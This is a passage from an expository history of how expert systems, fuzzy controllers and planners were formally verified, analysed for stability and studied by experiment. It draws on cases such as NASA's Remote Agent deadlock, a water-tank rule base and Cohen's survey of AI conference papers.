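After the repair, a bag holds at most 14 small items instead of 24. Once every bag has reached its limit, no rule can fire and the remaining groceries stay on the counter. The system still meets its requirement, but a system with no rules would meet it too. A customer who also wants every item packed has to add that requirement, and the builder will need a rule for opening new bags.

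### Proofs that do not depend on the engine's policy

The grocery proof covers every rule that could fire, so it holds whichever one the engine selects. Rushby and Whitehurst (1989) introduced a general version of this idea, called approximate semantics, in *Formal verification of AI software*. Rushby and Crow explain that approximate semantics describes what each rule does to working memory but not how the engine chooses among the rules. Anything proved from this description is true under every conflict-resolution policy.

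Suppose a doctor requires that a system using the anaemia rules never recommend iron for a patient with an enlarged spleen. The requirement holds if the engine prefers the most specific rule, but the builder can't prove it from the approximate description, because Rule A can fire for such a patient under other policies. The builder can fix this by adding "and does not have an enlarged spleen" to Rule A. The requirement then holds under every policy, as long as the nurse enters all the facts before the engine starts.

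A similar method can prove that a system will eventually stop. The builder looks for a quantity that gets smaller whenever a rule fires and can't keep shrinking for ever. In the grocery system, this could be the number of items left to pack. But a rule for opening new bags would not reduce that number, so the builder would need a different proof that the system won't open bags for ever.

It is harder to prove that the order of the rules makes no difference to the final result. Rushby and Whitehurst had hoped to use a standard mathematical test, which looks for situations where two rules compete and checks whether their results can later become the same. Rushby and Crow found that the test did not work for rules that depend on the absence of a fact. One of their examples has four rules:

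1. Replace A with B.
2. Replace A with C.
3. Replace B with D.
4. If E is absent, replace C with D.

The engine can apply either Rule 1, which replaces A with B, or Rule 2, which replaces A with C. Both B and C can become D, so the rules pass the test. But if working memory also contains E, Rule 4 can't fire. The final result is then D and E if the engine applied Rule 1, but C and E if it applied Rule 2.

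Other researchers avoided this difficulty by changing the language. In *Formal Verification of Pure Production Systems Programs*, Roman, Gamble and Ball (1991) considered only rule-based programs without conflict resolution. They wrote these in Swarm, a language that let them use proof methods from concurrent programming, where several processes run at once. In *Proving Properties Of Rule-Based Systems*, Waldinger and Stickel (1992) translated the rules, the workings of the rule language and facts about the subject into logical axioms. They could then use a theorem prover to check whether the rules were consistent or whether the system would always stop.

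### Trying it on an astronaut's backpack

Rushby and Crow tested some of these ideas on MMU FDIR, the prototype for diagnosing faults in NASA's manned manoeuvring unit. Astronauts wore this unit, a backpack with 24 gas thrusters, to fly outside a spacecraft. It had two control units, A and B, each with a primary and a backup mode. MMU FDIR had to detect a failure, find its source and select a working configuration.

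They began with four minimum requirements for any system of this kind:

- It detects every fault in a stated class.
- It does not report faults that do not exist.
- It leaves the equipment in a working or at least safe configuration.
- It never makes the equipment unsafe while looking for the fault.

They also drew a diagram of the procedure the program was meant to follow, and tried to prove that the rules followed it. The attempt failed because the program depended on rule order. The rules alone did not ensure that the program tested a suspect control unit before declaring it good, so a proof was impossible without considering the engine's policy.

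The program also violated some requirements for reasons unrelated to rule order. If the astronaut gave no command but a thruster was firing, the program went into an endless loop instead of reporting the fault. If the control unit received more than one command at a time, the program reported that the unit was working correctly without testing it.

The intended procedure was also flawed. When a control unit failed in its primary mode, the program tested the same unit in its backup mode before trying the other unit. This assumed that the two modes failed independently. Rushby and Crow believed that in the real backpack, failure of one mode almost certainly meant failure of the other, so the test could expose the astronaut to dangerous thruster firings. A proof that the rules followed the diagram would not have revealed this mistake, because the diagram contained it too.

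The case is less useful as a test of verification for systems that search, because Rushby and Crow concluded that MMU FDIR performed a fixed procedure and was not really AI. They reproduced its function in 100 lines of BASIC, a conventional language, while the original used 1,500 lines of rules.

### The Remote Agent

NASA's Remote Agent, a much more ambitious system, controlled the space probe Deep Space One in 1999, about 96 million kilometres from Earth. *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence* (Menzies and Pecheur, 2004) describes its three main parts. A planner turned general goals into detailed activities, an executive carried out the plan and issued commands, and a diagnostic system monitored the spacecraft. If a fault made the plan impossible, the executive could request a new one.

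Several processes ran at once in the executive, and their steps could occur in many orders. Two processes of ten steps each can be interleaved in 184,756 ways, and a test follows only one of them. A program called a model checker can cover all of them by exploring every state that the system can reach and looking for one that violates a requirement. In this example, each process can be at 11 different points, so there are only 121 combinations of positions to examine. But ten such processes have about 26 billion combinations, not counting the values of their variables. Engineers therefore usually check a simplified model of a program.

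In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues applied the model checker SPIN to the Remote Agent's executive early in development. They had to simplify its code and translate it by hand, which took substantial work. They found five errors in how the executive's processes interacted, and the developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them. According to *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN*, one of these errors revealed a major design flaw.

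When the Remote Agent first took control of Deep Space One, it froze despite a year of extensive testing. The cause was a deadlock, in which processes wait for one another and none can continue. Menzies and Pecheur explain that the deadlock required an unlikely sequence of events that had never occurred during testing. Controllers restarted the system two days later, and it achieved all its objectives.

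The deadlock came from an error identical to one that SPIN had found in a different part of the system. *Model Checking Programs* reports that programmers later introduced the error into a related module by leaving out a critical section, which is a group of steps that other processes may not interrupt. Suppose a process checks for a message, finds none, and then pauses until a signal restarts it. If the message and its signal arrive between the check and the pause, the process will wait for ever. A critical section prevents this by making the check and the pause a single step.

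This is strong evidence that model checking can find errors that extensive testing misses. But the guarantee is narrow, because checking one module did not protect another that contained the same mistake. The error concerned the timing of processes, which conventional programs also have to manage, so this evidence does not show whether anyone could have proved that the planner's knowledge was correct or that its plans were good.

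Menzies and Pecheur thought that the knowledge inside AI systems could be a good target for model checking. The models that a diagnostic program uses are often already abstract, so engineers can check them with little rewriting. Menzies and Pecheur cite work in which Pecheur and Simmons checked such models. For ordinary code, researchers built tools such as Java PathFinder, which checks Java programs directly, without translation by hand. Engineers still had to state the properties to check, and expressing them in formal logic could require scarce and expensive expertise.

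### What a proof leaves out

Some tasks have no independent standard of correctness. Rushby's example is a system that classifies aircraft as friendly or hostile. Its rules already contain everything its builders know about telling the two apart, so the builders have nothing else to check its answers against. They may still be able to rule out certain disasters. They could require the system to treat any aircraft as hostile if its fire-control radar has locked on to the user, and never to classify the same radar track as both a ship and a plane. But neither requirement would ensure that the system recognised a hostile aircraft that had not yet locked its radar on to the user.

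A proof also depends on its description of the world. If the shop starts selling a large item that weighs 5 lb, six will weigh 30 lb and may break a bag. The proof about the large-items rule is still valid for the old stock, but the shop can no longer rely on it. The backpack program had a similar weakness because it assumed that a control unit would receive one command at a time, although the real unit could receive several.

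Rushby discusses a further objection by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, who argued that people trust mathematical proofs because other mathematicians read and discuss them. They thought nobody would do this for a long proof produced by a machine. They imagined a programmer submitting 300 lines of code and returning hours later to find 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED".

Rushby replied that verification was more like arguing with an extremely sceptical colleague, because the theorem prover forces people to state every assumption. He and his colleagues had used one to verify a well-known algorithm for synchronising clocks, and found major flaws in the proof published in a journal, which the social process had missed. Rushby added that he trusted the corrected proof as much for what he had learned while arguing with the theorem prover as for its acceptance of the result.

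### Whether cheaper proof makes specification easier

By 2026, AI systems could write long proofs for a computer to check, including proofs about programs. This answers part of the old objection about cost, but the builder still has to decide what to prove. Rushby quotes the computer scientist Natarajan Shankar, who found that people using a proof-checker spent very little of their time proving theorems and much more of it finding counterexamples and correcting their definitions and claims.

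Proofs that are easy to produce can still help with this work by letting builders try out a specification and see its consequences. Suppose someone asks an AI system to write packing rules and prove that no bag will break. The system could leave every bag empty. If the customer adds that every item must go into a bag, it could use a separate bag for each item. If the customer then asks for the fewest possible bags, it could put the bread under the bottles. Even if each proof were flawless, the customer would still have to inspect the result to find the next missing requirement.

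This resembles a 1983 proposal by Balzer, Cheatham and Green, in which people would repeatedly revise a formal specification and a largely automatic process would turn it into a program. Partridge and Wilks objected that the proposal still assumed a formal specification was available. This is a smaller problem for a program that packs groceries, because a rough first specification is easy to write and its faults are easy to see. It remains a serious problem for a program that understands language, since the customer may not be able to write a useful first specification or recognise every failure in the resulting program.

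## Extending control theory to rules and plans

A proof such as the one about grocery bags shows that a system will never do a particular wrong thing. Control engineers also want to know whether the system will recover from disturbances. Gaines had found no real equivalent of this stability analysis in AI, but some engineers thought they could build one. They argued that it requires a measure of how far the system is from its target and a proof that this distance shrinks, but not linear equations or even numbers.

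### Rules for a steam engine

In London in the mid-1970s, Ebrahim Mamdani and Sedrak Assilian built the steam-engine controller that Gaines cited. They wanted to keep a small laboratory engine's boiler pressure and speed steady by adjusting the heat and the throttle. They wrote roughly two dozen rules of the kind a human operator might follow, such as "if the pressure is far too low and is not rising quickly, then increase the heat a lot".

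In this kind of controller, called a fuzzy controller, a condition such as "far too low" can hold to any degree between 0 and 1. The engine does not pick one rule. It carries out every rule whose condition holds to some degree, and blends the results. A simplified version for the boiler needs three rules:

- **About right.** If the pressure is about right, then add no heat.
- **Slightly low.** If the pressure is slightly low, then add 1 unit of heat.
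- **Far too low.** If the pressure is far too low, then add 5 units of heat.

Let "about right" hold fully at the target and "slightly low" hold fully at 10 units below it, with a gradual change between them. In the same way, "slightly low" gives way to "far too low" between 10 and 20 units below. At 14 units below, the pressure is slightly low to degree 0.6 and far too low to degree 0.4, so the controller adds

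0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 units of heat

At 14.1 units below, it adds 2.64. The rules are still readable, but the output no longer jumps at a threshold as it did with the rule that shut down a plant at 100 degrees.

Mamdani and Assilian's rules controlled the engine better than a conventional linear controller they had tuned by trial and error. The engine's characteristics changed as it ran, so settings that suited the linear controller at one time did not suit it at another. The comparison covered only one engine and one hand-tuned controller, so it did not establish that fuzzy control was better in general. *Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems*, a 1990 survey, nevertheless states that experience shows fuzzy controllers are superior to conventional ones. Passino and Yurkovich are more careful in *Fuzzy Control* (1998), where they call the method a practical alternative and compare many of their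 designs with conventional controllers.

### Proving that a fuzzy controller is stable

A controller that performs well on a laboratory engine may still be unsafe in an aircraft. Jenkins and Passino argued that engineers needed to analyse fuzzy controllers mathematically before using them, to avoid instability in demanding applications.

The boiler rules can be analysed this way if we add matching rules that cool the boiler when the pressure is too high and assume, for now, that each unit of heat raises the pressure by 1 unit before the next reading. At 10 units below the target, the controller adds 1 unit of heat, which removes a tenth of the error. At 20 units below, it adds 5, which removes a quarter. Further away it still adds 5, which is a smaller fraction of a larger error. The controller therefore always removes some of the error but never more than a quarter, so the pressure approaches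 the target from any starting point.

The same argument covers boilers that respond differently. If the boiler is seven times as responsive, the controller can remove up to seven quarters of the error. When it overshoots, the new error is at most three quarters of the old one, and when it doesn't, the error also shrinks. This holds whenever the responsiveness is above 0 and below 8. At 10, the proof no longer applies, and the controller can fail. Starting at 20 units below the target, it adds 5 units of heat and raises the pressure by 50, to 30 units above the target. It then cools by 5 units, which brings the pressure back to 20 below, and the cycle repeats forever. Engineers call such an oscillation a limit cycle.

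Real boilers take time to respond, so a proof has to track more quantities than the current error. Passino and Yurkovich describe methods based on the work of the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, who showed how to prove stability by finding a quantity that shrinks as the system runs. They use these and other methods to predict limit cycles and lasting errors, and to design controllers that avoid both. Their examples include an inverted pendulum, a hydrofoil and an underwater vehicle. *Stability indices for the global analysis of expert control systems* (Aracil, Ollero and García-Cerezo, 1989) proposed two classes of numerical index for rule-based controllers, one for stability at the system's resting point and one for the stability of the system as a whole. An engineer needs both because a controller that recovers from a small disturbance may not recover from a large one.

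According to Linkens (1990), in *AI in control systems engineering*, engineers turned to qualitative methods such as rules largely because they had no detailed mathematical model of many industrial processes. This is awkward for the programme because a proof of stability needs some model of the process, though it may not need a detailed one. For the boiler, it was enough to know that the responsiveness lay between 0 and 8.

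### Rules that supervise controllers

In 1986, Karl Johan Åström and colleagues proposed a different division of labour, which they called "expert control". A conventional controller adjusts the process from moment to moment, and an expert system oversees the controller. A rule might weaken the controller's response if the process has been oscillating for a minute, or switch to another controller when conditions change. Linkens calls this supervisory expert control, as opposed to direct expert control, in which the rules themselves operate the process.

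Supervision looks like a safe compromise, because engineers can prove that each conventional controller is stable. Unfortunately, these separate proofs do not cover the switching between controllers. Consider a steam engine with two of them:

- **Pressure controller.** After one step, the pressure error is 0 and the speed error is twice the previous pressure error.
- **Speed controller.** After one step, the speed error is 0 and the pressure error is twice the previous speed error.

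Either controller removes both errors if it runs for two steps. If the pressure error starts at 1 and the speed error at 0, the pressure controller's first step removes the pressure error but produces a speed error of 2. At the second step, there is no pressure error left to produce another speed error, so both errors are 0.

Adding a sensible supervisory rule, "use the controller for whichever error is larger", makes the error grow. The pressure controller again turns the pressure error of 1 into a speed error of 2. The rule then switches to the speed controller, which turns this into a pressure error of 4. After ten steps the error is 1,024. A rule that kept each controller running for at least two steps would have prevented this, but neither the supervisory rule nor the controllers look faulty by themselves.

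Engineers later developed theories of hybrid control systems, which Antsaklis describes as continuous processes controlled by discrete-state controllers. These theories treat the controller's switching as part of the system.

### Planners as controllers

A planner's actions and observations are usually symbols, such as "open the hatch" and "the hatch is closed", and subtracting one from the other makes no sense. Passino and Antsaklis (1989), in *A System and Control Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Intelligence Planning Systems*, argued that planners are still control systems. Antsaklis, Passino and Wang, in *An Introduction to Autonomous Control Systems*, summarise the argument as being that planners use general forms of techniques control engineers already use, but with symbols instead of numbers as inputs and outputs.

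The table applies the correspondence to a robot that repairs satellites, a task that Antsaklis and colleagues also use as an illustration.

| Control theory | Planning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | Problem domain | The satellite and its surroundings |
| Controller | Planner | The program that directs the robot |
| Target value | Goal | The satellite works again. |
| Control input | Action | Open the repair hatch. |
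| Disturbance | Unexpected event | The hatch jams. |
| Feedback | Monitoring the plan and replanning | The robot sees that the hatch is still closed and tries another way in. |
| State estimation | Situation assessment | The program works out from camera images whether the hatch is open. |
| System identification | World modelling | The program learns how much force the hatch needs. |
| Reachability | Existence of a plan | Some sequence of actions leads to a working satellite. |
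| Stability | Recovery from disturbances | The robot gets back on course after the hatch jams. |

The earliest planners already showed some of this correspondence. Painter, in *Knowledge-Based Control*, points out that the General Problem Solver, a program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, measured its progress by the distance between the current state and the goal. A feedback controller uses the error between the actual and desired output in much the same way. The textbook *Planning and Control* covers the two subjects side by side, including stability and observability (whether measurements are enough to work out the system's state).

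A simple calculation shows how much feedback can help. If a plan has 20 steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, a robot that doesn't check the result of each step will complete the plan only 36% of the time. If the robot notices each failure and can retry that step once, both attempts at a step fail only 0.25% of the time, and the robot completes the plan 95% of the time. This assumes that a failed attempt does no damage and that the second attempt is no more likely to fail than the first. The second assumption may well be false for a jammed hatch, so a planner also needs to be able to find another way in.

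The correspondence suggests questions to ask about a planner but does not answer them, as its supporters acknowledged. In 1988, Antsaklis and Passino wrote in *Autonomous Control Systems* that there were very few systematic techniques for modelling and analysing AI problem solvers. Two years later, Antsaklis and colleagues still said that nothing similar to the techniques of conventional control existed for autonomous controllers that combined symbols with numbers.

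### Rule bases as discrete-event systems

Passino and another colleague, Lunardhi, tried to supply such techniques for expert systems in the 1990s. They modelled the expert system and the process it controls as a discrete-event system, which has a set of separate states and jumps from one to another when an event occurs. Here the events include the firing of rules. The analysis concerns three main properties:

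- **Reachability.** From a given starting state, the system can get to one of the target states.
- **Absence of harmful cycles.** The system cannot go round the same states for ever without settling on a target state.
- **Stability.** If the system starts close enough to the target states, it stays as close to them as the engineer requires. Under a stronger version, it also eventually reaches them.

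One of their examples was the water-jug puzzle. In its usual version, a person has a 4-litre jug, a 3-litre jug and a tap, and has to measure out 2 litres. In whole litres, the jugs can hold 20 combinations of amounts. Only 14 are reachable from two empty jugs, because every move leaves at least one jug full or empty. No sequence of moves can put 1 litre in each jug, so a planner given that goal would fail however good its heuristics were.

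Their other example was a simple process-control problem. They concluded from the two examples that the knowledge base influences how well an expert system reacts to a changing environment, but that an engineer has to analyse the whole loop, including the inference engine, to characterise the system's behaviour fully. Analysing the whole loop distinguishes their method from the rule-base checkers. Preece, Grossner and Radhakrishnan, in *Validating dynamic properties of rule-based systems*, agreed that earlier work on verification had "largely neglected" a system's run-time properties.

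Stability proofs again use Lyapunov's idea. The engineer defines a distance from each state to the target states and shows that no permitted event increases it. To prove that the system also reaches the target, the engineer must show that the distance keeps falling until it is zero. De Schutter, reviewing Passino and K. L. Burgess's book *Stability Analysis of Discrete Event Systems* under the same title, considers this use of Lyapunov's idea the most important feature of their approach because it links discrete systems to the well-developed theory for conventional ones.

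The weaker version of stability can require very little of a discrete system. If every state outside the target is at least 1 unit away from it, "close enough" can mean "already there". The system then counts as stable if it stays in its target when undisturbed, even if it never returns after a disturbance. For most rule bases, the stronger version is the useful one.

### A tank with five levels

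A water tank has five possible levels, from 0 (empty) to 4 (full), and should be at level 2. An expert system controls it with three rules:

- **Fill.** If the level is below 2, then open the inlet, which raises the level by 1.
- **Drain.** If the level is above 2, then open the outlet, which lowers the level by 1.
- **Hold.** If the level is 2, then keep both valves closed.

The distance from the target is the number of levels between the current level and level 2. There are only five cases to check:

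| Level | Rule that fires | Next level | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fill | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | Fill | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Hold | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Drain | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Drain | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Whenever the distance is not 0, it falls by 1, so the tank reaches level 2 in at most two steps and stays there. If someone empties the tank with a bucket, it recovers in two steps. Only one rule applies at each level, so the conflict-resolution policy makes no difference.

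Other features of the engine can still matter. Passino and Yurkovich mention that some engines don't let a rule fire again if it has fired recently. With such an engine, the level in an empty tank would rise to 1 and stop, because only Fill applies at level 1 and it has just fired. The table would be wrong even though the rules had not changed. To repair the proof, the engineer would have to include the engine's record of recent firings in the state.

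Now suppose the owner wants some extra water for the morning and adds a fourth rule:

- **Reserve.** If the level is 2 and it is night, then open the inlet, which raises the level by 1.

The engine prefers the most specific rule, so at night it chooses Reserve over Hold. This adds one case:

| Level | Rule that fires | Next level | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, at night | Reserve | 3 | 0 | 1 |

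The proof fails here because the distance rises. At level 3, Drain fires and returns the tank to level 2, where Reserve fires again. The system lets water in and out all night, and the tank has extra water in the morning only if dawn happens to come at the right step.

A checker that compared pairs of rules could easily miss this, because Reserve looks like a deliberate exception to Hold, and the rule it clashes with, Drain, never applies at the same level. *Loop detection in rule-based expert systems* (Kuechlin, Lumpp and colleagues, 2004), a patent application assigned to IBM, described a method for detecting the conditions under which an expert system enters an erroneous endless loop of this kind.

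The owner might object that levels 2 and 3 are both acceptable at night. If the engineer counts both as targets, the distance is 0 at either level, the proof succeeds again, and the system counts as stable. But the valves still never stop operating, so a proof of stability does not rule out a wasteful cycle among the target states. A better repair is to delete Reserve and use 3 instead of 2 in the other three rules at night. The distance from level 3 then falls at every step until the tank reaches that level.

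### States, distances and models

The most common objection to this approach is that there are too many states, a problem that also limited model checking. Twenty tanks with five levels each have about 95 trillion combinations, far too many to list in a table.

A good measure of distance can make the table unnecessary. If the 20 tanks are separate, the engineer can add up their distances. Each rule changes only one tank, so checking the five cases for a single tank is enough.

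The proof is harder when tanks are connected. Suppose the first tank drains into the second, with the first at level 3 and the second at level 2. Draining the first lowers it to level 2 but raises the second to level 3. The total distance stays at 1, so the proof fails. But if the engineer counts each level of error in the first tank twice, the total falls from 2 to 1, and then to 0 when the second tank drains. The engineer doesn't have to list the states, but does have to find suitable weights. This gets more difficult as the number of connections grows, and may be impossible if water can also flow back.

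Another objection is that the distance between symbolic states may be arbitrary. Water levels have a natural order, but there is no obvious distance between anaemia and leukaemia. Natural measures can also mislead. A planner that loads aircraft might measure its distance from the goal by counting the vehicles not yet in place, but a sound plan may sometimes require taking one vehicle out to make room for another, which raises the count.

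This arbitrariness does not weaken a proof that the system reaches its goal, because any measure that passes the check is good enough. If a finite system always reaches its goal, at least one such measure exists, namely the largest number of rule firings that could remain before it does. For the original tank rules, this number happens to equal the distance in the table. In general, though, computing it requires following every possible run, which brings back the problem of too many states.

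The objection is more serious if people treat the distance as a measure of safety. A medical system that recommends iron and replaces this with further investigation at the next firing is only one step from its goal, but a doctor might act on the first recommendation before it is replaced. Planning a route is easier because roads have real lengths, and the straight-line distance to the destination never exceeds the distance by road. Standard search methods use such estimates to find the shortest route, and Antsaklis and colleagues report work that connects one of these methods, A*, with the theory of discrete-event systems.

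An incorrect model of the plant would also undermine this kind of proof, just as heavier groceries would undermine the proof about bags. If each valve moves the water by two levels instead of one, a tank at level 1 goes to level 3, then back to level 1, and never reaches level 2. If the tank leaks one level per step, opening the inlet only cancels the leak.

Symbolic models add a further source of error, because somebody has to decide where one symbol ends and another begins. Painter gives the example of a program that uses an aircraft's speed to classify it as taking off or landing. One standard way of scaling the curves puts the boundary at 175 knots, and another way of scaling the same curves puts it at 180. At 177 knots the two methods classify the aircraft differently, so a proof about what happens "during landing" would apply under one but not the other.

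Engineers can allow for some of this uncertainty by listing several possible results for each action and checking them all. If the inlet valve sometimes sticks, opening it may raise the level by 1 or leave it unchanged. The distance to the target still never increases, but proving that the tank reaches level 2 now requires assuming that the valve does not stick for ever. Feedback also helps because, as Antsaklis and colleagues note, it can work even when the model is inaccurate. This is why the boiler rules worked for a wide range of responses.

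The published examples were small, and none was on the scale of R1. Passino and Lunardhi analysed a puzzle and a simple control problem. A pendulum or a hydrofoil is physically complicated, but its state can be described with a few numbers. Antsaklis and colleagues recommended modelling only what the requirements depend on. For a thermostat, for example, a model of the house needs little more than whether the temperature is above or below a threshold. They also observed that people tended to replace AI methods with conventional algorithms as they came to understand a problem such as route planning. The tasks that are easiest to model may therefore be the ones that least need rules.

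R1 shows how hard it can be to find a measure of progress for a working expert system. The obvious measure, the number of components not yet placed, could rise during a run because R1 also added parts that were missing from the order. Counting all the components that the finished computer would need would avoid this problem, but working out what those components were was part of R1's task.

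## Studying AI systems by experiment

R1 had too many states to list and no obvious measure of progress, but anyone with access to it could run it and record what it did. Some researchers thought AI should make more use of this. They argued that when a program is too complex to analyse on paper, people should study it as biologists study an animal, by forming a hypothesis about why it behaves as it does, changing something, and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

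### Programs that surprise their authors

In a lecture published in 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon argued that computer science is an empirical discipline and described building a machine or program as putting a question to nature. Simon had earlier given the example of time-sharing, in which many people use one computer at once. The designers of the first time-sharing systems could not predict from theory how well they would perform, so they built some and observed them.

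A program is easier to study than an animal in some ways, because experimenters can read its code, repeat a run, or switch off one part and later restore it.

In 1987, Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum thought intelligence was so poorly understood that the best way to investigate it was to put hypotheses into programs and run them. In their view, progress depended on programs that could behave in ways their programmers did not expect. They also warned that "premature mathematization keeps Nature's surprises hidden".

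In *A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, Cohen (1991) replied that nobody can be surprised without an expectation. If a researcher has no idea how long a planner will take, neither three minutes nor three hours will surprise them. Forming an expectation requires some model of the program, though a rough one may be enough. He added that he knew of no field where attempts to build formal models had hindered progress.

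### Questions for each stage of research

Paul Cohen and Adele Howe, at the University of Massachusetts, had already tried to turn this attitude into a procedure. In 1988 they divided AI research into five stages and listed questions to ask at each. The table shows some of these questions.

| Stage | Questions |
|---|---|
| Narrow a topic to a task and a rough idea of how to do it | Does the task still represent a wider class? What has the researcher simplified away? How would anyone recognise a solution? |
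| Design a method | What does the method assume? When should it fail? Why should it suit this task? |
| Build a program | How faithfully does it carry out the method? Have its builders tuned it to one example? Can they predict its performance? |
| Design experiments | Do the test cases differ in important ways? What is the standard of comparison? |
| Run the experiments and analyse the results | Did the program perform as predicted? Why does it work or fail? What happens if the input is noisy or someone changes the program slightly? |

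A bad answer at any stage could send the researcher back to an earlier one. Cohen and Howe complained that most people thought of evaluation only as the last stage, when it might be too late. Cohen had built a program that chose investments, with a vague plan to compare its portfolios with an expert's, but there are so many good portfolios that two good ones rarely match.

They also wanted journals to publish negative results and further studies of existing programs, since AI systems took too long to build to be abandoned after one demonstration. A reviewer told them they were wasting their time because AI's methods were already fine.

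### Taking a program apart

One kind of experiment they recommended was the ablation study, in which the experimenter removes a component and measures how performance changes. Howe had run 125 experiments on configurations of a program that designed mechanical parts such as pulley systems. She removed components selectively because there was no other way to learn how their interactions affected the designs.

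Removing one component at a time can be misleading. Suppose a planner has a search heuristic and a set of learned rules, and an experimenter measures the share of problems it solves with each combination:

| | With the learned rules | Without the learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| With the heuristic | 90% | 88% |
| Without the heuristic | 87% | 40% |

Removing the rules lowers performance by 2 percentage points, and removing the heuristic lowers it by 3. Removing both lowers it by 50, because each can largely compensate for the loss of the other. An experimenter who removed only one at a time might therefore conclude that neither mattered much. Testing every combination is the safest approach, but a program with ten removable components has 1,024 combinations.

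Some programs stop working when they lose a component. Cohen and Howe suggested replacing the component with a simple one, such as a search that tries everything in order. If the program performs just as well, the original component was not the reason for its success.

Experimenters can also remove something from the program's surroundings. Cohen praised Oren Etzioni's study of PRODIGY, the planner that learned its own control rules. Etzioni thought PRODIGY succeeded mainly because of a feature of its test problems. The planner built its rules from explanations of why a choice had worked or failed. Some explanations were recursive, meaning that explaining how to reach one goal involved explaining how to reach another of the same kind. Etzioni believed the useful rules came from explanations that were not recursive.

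He tested this in two ways. He changed a simulated world of toy blocks so that it no longer offered nonrecursive explanations, and PRODIGY's performance got worse. He then wrote a program that extracted such explanations directly from the structure of the problems, and it matched PRODIGY on the original test problems. The second experiment suggests that PRODIGY did not need its own learning method to do well on those problems. Showing only that PRODIGY became faster with practice would not have revealed this.

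### What 150 papers left out

Cohen surveyed 150 of the 160 papers at the 1990 national AI conference in the United States to find out how common such experiments were. One person read all the papers and left out ten that he did not understand or that did not fit his categories.

| Content of the paper | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| At least one example | 133 |
| Some kind of analysis | 104 |
| Trials on a task beyond a single example | 63 |
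| A demonstration of performance | 45 |
| A hypothesis or prediction | 25 |
| A closer examination of a result, an unexpected result or a negative result | 24 |

Only four papers reported a negative result. Cohen did not count "the program will work" or "it will work better than another program" as a hypothesis. He also left out proofs about the worst case, since they don't show how often it occurs.

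The papers fell into two groups with little in common. In 104 of them, the researchers developed formal models or algorithms. They usually illustrated these with abstract puzzles, such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, or gave no example at all. Only four of the papers described a technique working inside a larger system. This approach was weak because its results might not matter in practice. One researcher proved that an algorithm could take exponential time, then added that a well-optimised version often gave good results.

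Another 37 papers described large systems for more realistic tasks but rarely explained why the systems worked. Among papers that described repeated trials, only 36% of the system papers demonstrated performance, compared with 91% of the model papers. Only 11% of all system papers contained a hypothesis, a follow-up or an unexpected or negative result.

Eight papers combined models with systems, and five of these contained such evidence. Cohen concluded that researchers needed to combine the two. This is plausible, but eight papers is a very small sample, and researchers who already had a hypothesis may have been more likely to build a model. Cohen acknowledged that he had only indirect evidence about the cause of the problem and that nobody had checked whether a second reader would classify the papers the same way.

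His criticism of demonstrations does not depend on the counts. The claim "my system can do this" is almost impossible to refute, because a programmer whose system fails can keep changing it until it succeeds. Readers cannot tell from the success which part was responsible or when the system will fail. Names make this worse, because if a programmer calls a component "the scheduler", readers may accept whatever it does as scheduling. Drew McDermott (not the McDermott who built R1) had complained about such "wishful mnemonics" in 1976.

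### A model that predicts the next result

Cohen called his mixed method MAD, for modelling, analysis and design. The researcher studies the environment, models how the environment and the system's design cause the system's behaviour, and uses the model to design the system. The researcher then predicts the behaviour, tests the prediction, explains any unexpected results and tries to extend the model to other systems. No paper in the survey reported all these steps.

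One of his examples was a heuristic for repairing schedules, which Steven Minton and colleagues studied. It starts with a complete but faulty schedule, picks a task that conflicts with others, and moves it to the time with the fewest conflicts. Suppose each task has k possible times, of which one is correct, and shares constraints with c other tasks. Let p be the probability that a wrong time conflicts with any one of those tasks, and let d be the number of tasks still at the wrong time. If d is less than pc, then

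probability of choosing a wrong time ≤ (k − 1) × e^(−2(pc − d)²/c)

The formula follows from the number of conflicts each time produces. A wrong time conflicts with about pc other tasks, while the correct time conflicts with at most d, because it can conflict only with tasks that are misplaced. The correct time is therefore easier to recognise when fewer tasks are misplaced.

With 4 possible times, 50 constraints per task and p = 0.5, a wrong time causes about 25 conflicts. If 10 tasks are misplaced, the chance of a mistake is at most 0.04%. With 15 it is at most 5.5%, and with 20 the formula's limit is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The model therefore predicts that the heuristic will repair a nearly correct schedule well but may help little with a very bad one. The formula makes simplifying assumptions, such as a single correct solution, but an experimenter can use it to decide which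 quantity to vary and to predict the result. Minton and colleagues used the heuristic to schedule space shuttle payloads, among other things.

Some researchers thought that complex systems were unpredictable in principle and that builders could only try many designs and keep the best. Cohen replied that a rough model of a bottleneck, rather than of the whole system, may be enough to show which of two designs will be faster.

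Matt Ginsberg raised another objection, comparing AI with medieval chemistry. People could try any recipe they liked for turning lead into gold, he said, but they would not succeed until someone invented nuclear physics. On this view, it was too early to build systems. Cohen thought the systems were still useful because theorists could learn from them which of their assumptions were false and which problems arose in practice.

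### Fighting simulated forest fires

Cohen's group used this method on Phoenix, a test bed (a simulated world with adjustable conditions for studying agents). *Trial by Fire* (Cohen, Greenberg and colleagues, 1989) described the method as a search for relationships between agents' design, behaviour and environment.

The setting is Yellowstone National Park, reconstructed from military map data. Fires spread faster in brush than in mature forest, and the wind pushes them along and uphill. They can jump rivers and roads. Bulldozers try to contain them by cutting firelines, strips cleared of anything that burns, while watchtowers, helicopters and fuel trucks help. An agent called the fireboss sends the others instructions, but each decides how to carry them out. The fire keeps burning while the agents decide what to do, and each agent has fast reflexes for immediate danger and a slower component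 for planning.

Hart and Cohen describe the test bed in *Collected Notes from The Benchmarks and Metrics Workshop*, edited by Drummond, Kaelbling and Rosenschein (1991). They could write scripts that fixed where and when fires started, how the wind changed, and how many bulldozers were available. The program recorded how much computing time the agents used, how long actions waited before an agent carried them out, and how much forest and how many houses and agents were lost. By June 1990, the group had run more than 2,000 fire-fighting episodes.

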